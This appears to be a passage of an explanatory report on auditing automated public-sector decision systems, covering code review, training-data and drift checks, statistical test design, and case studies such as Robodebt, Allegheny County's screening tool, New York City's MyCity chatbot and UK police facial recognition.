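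The dispute over FST continued after disclosure. The laboratory stood by its results, and the overwhelming majority of New York trial judges who considered FST accepted it, according to *The People of the State of New York v. Marcus Thompson*, a 2019 opinion from the New York Supreme Court, New York County. The judge who wrote the opinion had excluded FST evidence, but mainly because scientists disagreed about its methods and could not examine the tool themselves.

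In the Arkansas case, the recipients could prove the lack of public notice without the code, and that was enough to stop the algorithm. Correcting the code would have helped people whose conditions the software had miscoded, but not those whose hours fell because the formula, correctly applied, allowed fewer.

*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) divides accountability into information, explanation and the possibility of consequences. Source code supplies part of the information. In both cases the consequences depended on courts, and a member of the public who downloads a program cannot impose them. *State of the Evidence*, a literature review by Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido (2023), cites a definition of access under which independent experts must be able to inspect an algorithm and assess whether it breaks any rules. A confidential inspection could meet that definition,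 and the agency could still give people like Dana the rule and the facts behind their own result.

### What code reveals about a trained model

People wrote the rules in FST and the Arkansas algorithm, but Dana's model learned its weights from old claims. A reviewer could confirm that the training program has no errors and still not know how heavily the model penalises people who move.

The surrounding code is still worth reviewing because it determines which facts about an applicant reach the model, how the program handles missing values, which file of weights it loads and where the threshold lies. Reviewers can also find from the training code that developers tested the model on the same claims they trained it on, which makes it look more accurate than it is.

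If a government office uses a language model, a reviewer can read the model's instructions and the code that processes its replies. For example, a program that flags an application whenever the word "error" appears in the reply will also flag one when the reply is "no error found". The reviewer can find that mistake by reading the code, but can't find out why the model produces "error found" for another application. To investigate that, the office needs to test the model's behaviour, either through the vendor's service or with the model files. Journalists obtained these files for Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model.

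### Skills, time and access

A review needs a programmer who knows the language of the code and a caseworker or lawyer who knows the rules. It also needs a statistician if the program contains a statistical formula. These people have to talk to one another during the review. When the maker of a rival DNA program, TrueAllele, proposed to ban email during a review of its code, Adams objected that he would need to consult biologists and statisticians.

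Estimates of how long a review takes vary widely. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and its co-founder Mark Perlin told the New Jersey court that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. Adams and Matthews put the effective rate at about 200 lines an hour, which would cut the time to 850 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. Perlin was arguing against the disclosure that Adams and Matthews were seeking. Their rate comes from a general study of code reviews, so it may be too fast for dense mathematics, but not every line needs equal care, and analysis tools speed up the work. At the faster rate, a 5,000-line benefits program would take about 25 hours to read. Building the program, tracing the rules and rerunning cases could easily take longer.

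The conditions of access can make a review useless. TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let an expert view the code under video surveillance and take notes by hand, with an automatic fine of $1 million for any breach. The expert could not have built or run the program. The defence instead proposed that the company supply a computer on which the expert could use analysis software and copy relevant lines into a report, with no outside disclosure. In 2021, the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey held that the defendant was entitled to the code and development records under a suitable protective order. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports that reviewers who had been limited to pen and paper later won an electronic copy that they could run and test.

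An agency that agrees to a confidential inspection should ask for similar terms. According to a 2018 article in The Champion, a magazine for criminal defence lawyers, an expert also needs any training data.

### Machine-checked proofs

Tests cover only the cases that somebody chose to run. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input within a stated range, and another program checks the proof. The method has been too expensive for ordinary government software. Proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification took 20 person-years.

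AI is reducing the effort that formal verification takes. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with the company's partner Theorem in which its language model, Claude, wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Anthropic sells Claude, but a buyer does not have to trust the company or its model that a proof is valid, because a proof checker verifies each step, though the buyer still has to read exactly what the proof establishes.

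The proofs concern security properties. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and it does not show that the output is correct. The seL4 proof covered much more of what the software was supposed to do, so the two efforts are not directly comparable.

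A proof of memory safety would not have exposed the fault in FST, because a program can discard evidence without any memory error. Nor would it expose the fault in line 3 of the housing program. To catch that fault, someone would have to turn the policy into a precise specification, such as "if the register has no record, the income gap is zero", and try to prove that the program meets it. The proof would fail. But if whoever wrote the specification had also assumed that a missing record means no pay, the proof would succeed and Dana would still get a score of 100.

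Even with a correct specification, a proof does not check the payroll data or the choice of weights. For a model as simple as Dana's, a proof could show that a larger income gap never lowers the score, but not that 0.5 is a fair weight for a change of address. To prove that a language model summarises case files correctly, the office would first have to define a correct summary precisely enough for a computer to check.

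For a small agency, a more practical use of AI may be to have a language model draft the table that links written rules to lines of code. A person would still have to check each entry and look for steps the model left out. Reviewers could use the time this saves to do the reverse pass, from the code back to the rules.

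## Reviewing training data and live inputs

The housing program can follow every written rule and still flag the wrong people if there is something wrong with the old claims used to set its weights or with the payroll entries it receives.

### Where the training data came from

The reviewer starts by listing each source of the training data, the years it covers and the law or agreement that lets the office use it. Permission to hold a record does not always include permission to train a model on it. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, one of the two checklists that Shen and colleagues examined, requires agencies to make sure data is traceable and to collect, use, keep and dispose of it lawfully.

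The reviewer next checks coverage. Under the other checklist, from the World Economic Forum, data should be reasonably recent and represent the population the system will serve. Suppose the office trained Dana's model on claims made at the counter, before it introduced an online form. People who apply online may be younger and move more often. The reviewer compares the two groups by age, district and household type, and asks which claims the office left out of the training data, such as those that applicants withdrew. If large families make up 10 per cent of applicants but 1 per cent of the training records, the model has learned to score them almost entirely from smaller families' claims.

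### What the label measures

A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict. For Dana's model, the label is whether a past claim contained an error. An office might use that one label for deliberate fraud, a forgotten pay slip and a clerk's typing mistake. To test the labels, the reviewer can ask two caseworkers to judge the same 100 old claims separately, then count how often they agree with each other and with the record. Shen and colleagues list agreement checks among the methods that already work, but nobody can yet say how a given level of disagreement affects a system's decisions.

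A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Shen and colleagues cite healthcare algorithms that predicted patients' costs and used the predictions to measure how ill the patients were. Minority patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them, and even a correct forecast of their costs could understate their need.

Records of past investigations have a similar weakness, because they reflect whom investigators chose to check. Suppose the office has 2,000 old claims, half of them from people who had moved, and errors are equally common in both groups. Investigators believed movers were risky, so they checked far more of the movers' claims, picking at random within each group.

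| | Movers | Non-movers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims that contain an error | 100 | 100 |
| Claims checked | 600 | 100 |
| Errors found | 60 | 10 |
| Errors found, as a share of all claims | 6% | 1% |
| Errors found, as a share of checked claims | 10% | 10% |

If the office labels every unchecked claim "no error", the model learns to treat movers as six times as likely to make an error. Its predictions then direct investigators back to movers, and what the investigators find goes into the next set of training records. Rotterdam also trained its welfare-fraud model on past investigations.

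Training only on the checked claims solves the problem in this example because the investigators picked at random, but real investigators follow tips and hunches. If they opened a non-mover's file only after a tip-off, the error rate among checked non-movers would be higher than the rate among all non-movers, and the reviewer could not correct it without knowing how the investigators chose which files to open. Checking a random sample of all claims and using those results as labels is safer, although it takes time away from investigating suspicious cases.

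### Missing values and stand-ins for protected traits

A blank field can mean zero, unknown, never asked or a failed lookup. The reviewer counts the blanks in each field by year and by group, then checks what the program does with them. Missing values may also have been recorded as zeros. For example, if clerks used to type 0 when they did not know someone's pay, the training data will include people with jobs but no income. An unusually large number of exact zeros suggests this has happened. Deleting incomplete records would remove people with irregular work from the data, because their records probably have more gaps.

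Removing ethnicity, sex or age from the data does not stop a model from using them indirectly. A postcode can stand in for ethnicity, and part-time hours for sex. The reviewer can test for this by trying to predict the trait from the remaining fields. If the prediction works, the next step is to compare the model's scores and error rates across groups. A field may help predict errors and still put a protected group at a disadvantage. Whether the office may use such a field is a legal question.

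Case notes and other free text are harder to review than columns of numbers. A reviewer can count documents by date and office, but Shen and colleagues leave open whether such counts are enough without analyzing the content.

### Checking live inputs

Every field the program receives should have a written rule for its type, unit, permitted range and handling of blanks. For weekly pay, the rule might require a number from 0 to 5,000. That would reject "three hundred" and −300 but accept the $600 in Dana's record after the register switches to fortnightly figures. To catch the switch, the office has to compare each day's entries with earlier ones and with what applicants declared. Entries that fail a check should go to a caseworker, because a program that replaces them with zero creates the fault described in the previous section.

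When a program matches records between databases, it may attach the pay of someone with the same name to Dana's application, or miss Dana's own record because only one database hyphenates her surname. Looser matching rules reduce missed records but produce more wrong matches. The office can measure both errors only if someone checks a sample of matched applications and a sample of unmatched ones by hand.

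Some records were correct when entered but are now out of date. Each entry therefore needs the date of its last update, and the office needs an age limit, such as 60 days for pay, after which a caseworker checks with the applicant. If the system uses a language model, reviewers should also check that the model received the whole application, that scanned pages are readable and that the policy documents it retrieves are current.

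### Measuring drift

Like the housing office, lenders cannot check a score straight away, since they can wait a year to find out whether a borrower defaults. In the meantime they compare current applicants with the people in the data used to build the model. Their usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI:

PSI = sum over categories of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

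Here ln is the natural logarithm. The expected shares come from the training data and the actual shares from recent applications. Suppose the share of applicants with two or more address changes has risen from 20 to 30 per cent:

| Address changes | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
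| Two or more | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.063** |

By convention, a value below 0.1 counts as stable, one between 0.1 and 0.25 as a moderate change, and anything higher as a major change, so 0.063 is stable. But *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) calls such rules of thumb difficult to justify statistically. One reason is that they ignore sample size. If the office receives 50 applications a month, chance alone would push this index above 0.1 in about one month in twelve. With 5,000 applications, chance would almost never produce a value as high as 0.063. A significance test takes sample size into account, but with very large samples it also flags differences too small to matter.

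The thresholds also do not reflect how the model uses a field. Dana's model flags an applicant with no address changes at an income gap of about 16 per cent, but flags an applicant with two at only about 6 per cent. The shift in the table could therefore produce many more flags despite its "stable" index. If the model did not use address changes, the index would still be 0.063, but the shift would have no effect on flags. A high index is a good reason to investigate, but the scores may have become less accurate even when the index is low.

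Du Pisanie and colleagues add that such measures cannot distinguish a change in the population from a change in how a field is measured. If a new lender runs a credit check on everyone for marketing, everyone's count of recent credit enquiries goes up, though nobody has become a worse risk. Changes in two fields can also cancel out in the average score, so the office should calculate the index for each field. None of these calculations will reveal that the correct answers for the same inputs have changed, for example because the benefit rules have changed.

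### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of social security. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), found that the scheme's method was inaccurate and did not comply with the law. The problems were in the scheme's inputs and in what the program did with them. It had no trained model, so there were no training data to review.

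The Department of Human Services had long compared the income that recipients reported with tax office records. It used the differences to choose about 20,000 files a year for manual review, in which an officer contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt treated the tax figure itself as evidence of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it, according to the commission's overview, reproduced by barnoldlaw in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, but the program took a tax figure that often covered a whole year and divided it evenly across the fortnights.

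Suppose Lee earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. Lee correctly reports no income while on benefits.

Annual income = 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000

Averaged income = A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The program counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of Lee's 13 benefit fortnights, or A$13,000 in total. The debt is the benefit Lee would have lost at that income. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight, the debt is 13 × 0.5 × A$900 = A$5,850, although Lee owes nothing. The program also underestimates Lee's income in the first half of the year, but this does not reduce the debt because Lee claimed no benefits then.

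Every tax figure in this example is correct and would pass a format check, a range check and a comparison with the employer's records. To find the fault, a reviewer has to check whether the figure covers the period the law specifies. Source code review could also have found it, since the line that divides by 26 contradicts the rule on actual fortnightly income.

The department could have checked how often incomes were steady enough to average. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, later did this for the commission and described the results on the website Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with about 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment payment and between 5 and 10 per cent of those on parenting payments. The records began in 2010, so several years of data were available before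 the scheme started.

The scheme also had more ordinary input errors. The program could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, and it sometimes deleted income that people had declared. The department wrote to former recipients at the addresses on its files, many of them years old, and averaged the income of anyone who did not reply. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

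In February 2017, the research group Data61 began a report on the accuracy of the tax data. The commission found it of limited use because the data supplied to Data61 contained an error, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Even a sound report on the accuracy of the annual totals would have missed the main fault.

Some officials knew about the legal problem from the start. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another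 misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission, and it cleared four other people. An outside reviewer who relies on the agency's account of how it uses its data can reach the wrong conclusion in the same way.

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019 and decided in 2020 to cancel the debts. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment that approved A$475 million in new compensation. One SBS report gives almost the same sum but about 526,000 recipients, so the number of people is less certain than the amount. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme has instead cost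 it more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News's *Robodebt victims share in millions* (2026).

### Allegheny County's screening tool

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool draws on records of past welfare contacts, criminal justice, behavioural health and public benefits. It estimates the chances that a child will be placed outside the home and that there will be another call about the child, and shows staff a score from 1 to 20. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

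Some of the scores were wrong because the program's live database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the records, such as a family's earlier contacts with child welfare. Other inputs changed for ordinary reasons, such as when staff later identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the inputs, compared the scores staff had seen with those they should have seen, and found that most were the same or close.

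Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of the cases that it labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore overruled some of the mistaken labels, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval. Not all of the investigations into mislabelled cases were bad decisions, because what the caller said could justify an investigation whatever the score.

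Staff did better when the score was too low. Among cases shown with scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. They investigated cases that should have been mandatory about equally often, whatever score they saw. When the score was too high, their decisions showed no such clear pattern except in the highest range.

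De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff could correct for the errors because they heard the calls, could look up the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study looked back at real cases, so it cannot show which of these factors mattered most, or whether people trained with the tool from the start would do as well. Robodebt's designers removed much of this protection. They left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online, and aimed to keep staff out of most cases.

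Staff corrected individual decisions, but that did not repair the queries. According to the paper, workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. A simple input check could also have exposed it. If 30 per cent of families in the training data had an earlier child welfare case, but the live queries found one for only 5 per cent, the stability index would be about 0.52, far above the customary threshold for a major change. To catch smaller errors, the county could save the program's inputs, look up a sample of them again the next day and compare the two.

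### Access, privacy and staff time

A reviewer needs the individual training records, since a summary can hide duplicates and false zeros. The reviewer also needs a description of each field and the query that selected the records, and needs to talk to the people who investigated the claims. For live inputs, the office has to save the values the program received, because someone may later correct the database they came from.

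People gave the office these records to claim a benefit, so a privacy officer or lawyer should confirm that the law also allows their use in a review. If another agency owns the payroll register, its agreement with the office should cover testing as well as daily lookups. The legality of sharing data can be uncertain even in a large programme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme saw a "serious question" over whether the tax office had lawfully given the scheme its matched data, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The commission recommended legal advice on the whole exchange between the agencies and full documentation of each step in their data-matching programs.

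Most data review can use codes in place of names, on a computer that the office controls, but reviewers need the names to check matches between databases. To test for unequal treatment, they also need data on protected traits, which the office may not hold or may not be allowed to use. A statistics agency that already holds this data might be able to link the records and return only totals for large groups.

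Checking by hand takes the most time. At half an hour a file, a caseworker needs 100 hours to examine 200 matches. If 10 of them are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3 and 9 per cent. A sample of this size can reveal a serious problem but not a small change from last year. Automated checks take little effort to run once a programmer has written them, but someone has to investigate the alerts. If the office tests 20 fields a week and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it will average one false alarm a week. Caseworkers often see odd values first, so they need a way to report them. The commission recommended better channels for feedback from frontline staff.

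### Faults that data review misses

Data review does not find mistakes in the program's logic. The programmer multiplied Dana's weekly pay by 4 instead of 52/12, but the payroll entry and the old claims were correct.

Data review also misses harm from the way an office uses an accurate score. Suppose the labels are reliable, the register is up to date and a score of 35 means a 35 per cent chance of an error. If the office flags people with that score and stops their payments until a caseworker has seen their documents, about two thirds of them lose their rent money even though their claims are correct.

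## Probing responses with test cases

Data review would miss a mistake in the pay conversion, but anyone who submits Dana's application and knows the right score will notice it. That person needs only a way to submit cases and read the responses, not access to the code, the weights or the training data.

### From the rule to the test case

Before running each case, the tester writes down the correct response based on the law and the office's policy. For Dana without a payroll record, for example, the policy gives a score of 12. If the system answers questions in text, the tester lists the facts an acceptable answer must include, the statements it must not include and the legal provision that decides the question. A tester who writes this list after reading the responses may accept a fluent answer that is wrong.

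Some test cases have two defensible answers. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a study of how public bodies check AI, describes a question in the UK Parliament about a women's refuge in financial crisis. Human coders filed it under law and crime, but a language model sometimes filed it under social welfare. The tester should decide in advance whether to accept both answers.

Ordinary cases can come from a random sample of recent applications, with the names removed. The tester adds cases close to the threshold and rare cases, such as an applicant with two employers. Questions for a chatbot should use the public's own words, including spelling mistakes, and cover the languages in which the office serves people.

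Dana's model needs only one run per case, but a language model's answers vary, so the tester submits each prompt several times and keeps every answer. The tester then applies a written rule for what passes, which covers how to count refusals, partly correct answers and questions that the system answers correctly four times out of five. According to Yorke, one UK government testing framework gives an illustrative threshold in which reviewers find more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. An office that gives legal advice could hardly accept one unlawful answer in five, so it needs a threshold that suits its task.

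The office reruns the whole set of test cases after any change to the model, the prompt, the settings or the documents the system retrieves. It should store the full responses with the date, version and settings. Yorke ran 17 configurations of a model but could analyse only the eight whose labels and scores survived the deletion of a cloud environment.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a fault produces a wrong response in a share p of real applications, and the office tests n applications that it picks at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

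1 − (1 − p)^n

| Random tests | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault | Highest plausible failure rate if every test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 1% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 0.1% |

With 300 tests, the office will almost certainly see a fault that affects 1 application in 100 and will probably miss one that affects 1 in 1,000. If the office handles 50,000 applications a year, the rarer fault still produces 50 wrong responses.

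The last column gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate when all n tests pass. This is the rate p at which n passes in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the office can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. If 6 of the 300 fail, the best estimate is 2 per cent, with a plausible range of about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent.

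The first formula also applies when a tester repeats a single question. If a chatbot answers a question unlawfully one time in ten, a tester who asks it five times has a 41 per cent chance of seeing an unlawful answer, and needs to ask 29 times for a 95 per cent chance. But asking ten questions 30 times each tests only ten questions, so the tester cannot use 3/300 as a bound for other questions.

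### Why chosen cases give no failure rate

Suppose 2 per cent of applicants are missing from the payroll register and the program scores all of them wrongly. Fifty random tests have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one such applicant. A tester who thinks to write a case for such an applicant will find the fault on the first attempt.

That failure does not show how many applicants the fault affects. If the tester writes ten cases about missing records and ten about other things, half will fail, but only because the tester chose that mix. To find the number affected, the office has to count the applicants with no register entry.

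It can also combine the two approaches by sorting real applications into groups and testing a random sample from each. Suppose it tests 100 ordinary applications, 100 close to the threshold and 100 with rare circumstances, and 1, 10 and 30 of them fail. The raw failure rate is 41 out of 300, or 13.7 per cent. If the groups make up 90, 8 and 2 per cent of real applications, the rate that applicants face is much lower:

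0.90 × 1% + 0.08 × 10% + 0.02 × 30% = 2.3%

### Pairs that differ in one trait

To find out whether a trait affects the response, the tester submits the same application twice, changing only that trait. With Dana's model, any difference between the two scores must come from the change. With a language model, some differences arise by chance, so the tester needs to compare many pairs and check whether the differences tend to go in the same direction.

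Suppose the office submits each of 200 applications twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's. The response is the same in 182 pairs. The system flags only the woman's version in 14 pairs and only the man's in 4. If the name made no difference, each of these 18 pairs would be equally likely to have the woman's or the man's version flagged, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3 per cent of the time. This calculation, called an exact McNemar test, gives fairly good evidence that the name matters.

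Paired tests can miss unequal treatment that works through proxies for the trait. Changing Dana's sex would not change her score, even if the model mistakenly flagged more women than men because women in the district moved more often. The office still has to compare error rates across groups to find that.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The chatbot used Microsoft's AI service and information from more than 2,000 city web pages. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a republished March 2024 investigation, describes how the chatbot answered reporters' questions about housing, employment and consumer law.

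The chatbot said that landlords did not have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, although city law forbids refusing them, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or their family lives. It also said that a restaurant could refuse cash and that employers could take workers' tips, both of which are illegal. When a housing director at a legal aid organisation ran her own tests, the chatbot said there was no limit on residential rents. The reporters found similar errors in other languages.

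One reporter got the correct answer about vouchers, but ten colleagues who asked the same question all got the wrong one. An official who tried the question once could have seen the correct answer and stopped testing.

The reporters chose their questions and did not publish how many they asked, so their work gives no failure rate. A city spokesperson replied that the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers, which could also be true. But the city did not need a failure rate to know it had a serious problem, because any landlord might ask the voucher question.

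Mayor Eric Adams said the city had passed the whole story to the team responsible for the chatbot, according to THE CITY (2024), which co-published the investigation. Entrepreneur magazine then tried the chatbot, which answered some of The Markup's questions correctly but gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour instead of $16. The city's developers had seen only the published questions, which shows why an agency should withhold some of its test cases.

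The city's later claims of improvement were hard to check. At a council hearing in October 2024, an official said changes had reduced errors, but the official had no figures available, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024). More than a year later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers. Auditors asked it how far from the property line a restaurant could leave its trash. The chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer to the same question.

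The auditors also tried small changes in wording. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" got no useful answer, while "5 year old kid" got a detailed one. They warned that such differences could disadvantage people who speak English as a second language. That is plausible, but they did not report how often they tried each version, and a chatbot whose answers to the same question vary could have produced this difference by chance.

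The city's technology office told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95 per cent accurate. The office calculated this rate using the number of recorded question-and-response entries as the denominator. When the auditors used the number of questions people had asked instead, the rates for August 2025 fell to between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent. The office also left out responses that it had marked as having "room for improvement". A scoring rule written before the test would have settled which denominator to use and how to treat those responses. The auditors recommended structured testing, and the office replied that it already did this. Its evidence was a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which had too little detail to show whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

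In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said closing it could save money, after a member of his transition team saw the journalists' reporting. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It had stayed online for almost two years after the first published tests.

### A police facial recognition system

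The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, measured failure rates for software that UK police use to identify people in photographs after an incident. The government published the laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies*, in December 2025. Police submit an image, and the software compares it with custody photographs and returns those whose similarity score exceeds a threshold.

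The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images, most of them real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, so a correct search would find it. In the other 3,914, it contained none, so any match above the threshold was a false positive.

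| Threshold | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | Correct matches found, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |

At 0.80, the difference between White volunteers and the other two groups was much too large to be due to chance. The false positive rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for Black men, so a test that compared only ethnic groups would have missed the worst result. The precise ratios are less reliable, because the rate of 0.04 per cent among White volunteers amounts to about one false positive, and one more would have doubled the rate.

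These errors put people in the database at risk, rather than the people in the submitted photographs. Someone in the database could become a suspect because they look like the person in a submitted photograph, who usually belongs to the same ethnic group.

At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives. For 3,914 searches, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the false positive rate at 0.08 per cent. But the laboratory used several photographs of each volunteer, and photographs of the same person tend to give the same result. Counting each volunteer as one test raises the bound to 0.75 per cent, and the appropriate figure lies between the two. The higher threshold also makes the system miss more correct photographs, and the miss rate differs by ethnic group. The system found the correct photograph in 97.9 per cent of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3 per cent for White volunteers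 and 86.9 per cent for Black volunteers.

The threshold used in real searches, and so the row of the table that applies, is not public. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the Home Office and police chiefs refused to state it. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that, at the operational setting, the software finds a true match in over 99 per cent of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between ethnic groups are large.

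Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey report that the chiefs reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. The drop does not show how many useful leads the police lost, because a higher threshold removes wrong matches as well as correct ones. The reversal would have been harder to justify if the police had agreed before the test how large a difference between groups and how many missed matches they would accept.

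The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the results only in late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The results apply to one version of the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police use version 5.5, which the vendor released in 2020, and that the software has since reached version 5.9. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. According to Biometric Update, the laboratory found that this software identified every volunteer correctly and produced no false positives in any group across a range of thresholds. This result is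 much better, but the laboratory used the same set of photographs, so the small number of volunteers limits this test too.

### One model in eight configurations

An agency that uses a language model also chooses the model's instructions, any examples and the format of the reply. Yorke tested how much these choices matter by having GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics. The study compared the results of eight configurations with one another and with human coders' labels. One configuration included no examples, and another had the model reason before it answered.

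Overall accuracy ranged from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent across configurations, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But 24.3 per cent of the questions received different labels from different configurations. If each question were a citizen's request and the label decided which team handled it, about a quarter of the requests could go to a different team depending on the configuration, and the overall accuracy figures would not show this.

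Some of this variation would have occurred without changing the configuration. Yorke ran the default configuration five times at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 2.78 per cent of labels. The other configurations disagreed with the default on 5.0 to 11.6 per cent, so changing the configuration altered about two to four times as many labels as running the model again. These figures give a fairer comparison than the 24.3 per cent, which counts a question if even one of the eight configurations differs. The repeats took place five months after the main experiment, and the vendor may have changed the model in between, so the configurations may not account for the whole difference.

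The overall results varied less than the individual labels. The same five topics were the most common under all eight configurations, but the top two changed places in three of them. Any configuration would have given an official a rough idea of what Parliament discussed, but one who wanted to know which topic came first would have needed to check.

The configurations sometimes agreed on a wrong label. All eight gave 908 questions the same label, and 191 of those labels differed from the human one. When Yorke dropped the questions on which the configurations disagreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, although no label had changed. An agency that removes "unclear" cases from its test set can improve its test results in the same way.

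The overall figure also concealed that the model almost always disagreed with the human coders on questions about public lands. Across the eight configurations, 440 of the 480 labels for that topic differed from the human label. Yorke had picked 60 questions from most topics, however common they were, so the accuracy figures do not show how the model would perform on an ordinary week's questions. The experiment covers one model and one task, and other systems may vary more or less. An agency should at least test the exact configuration it plans to use, because a vendor's result for the same model may come from a different configuration.

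### When good test results mislead

Test cases are often tidier than real ones. The laboratory's photographs of volunteers were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police often search with images from security cameras and doorbells. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that some users had submitted images that were blurred or showed several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. The national database is also roughly a hundred times the size of the test database, with about 19 million images. A larger database contains more lookalikes, so false positives are likely to be more common at the same threshold.

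The laboratory tested only the software, although trained staff are supposed to check every match. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence. An agency can include its staff in a test by slipping invented cases into their normal work, if it removes them before anyone acts on them.

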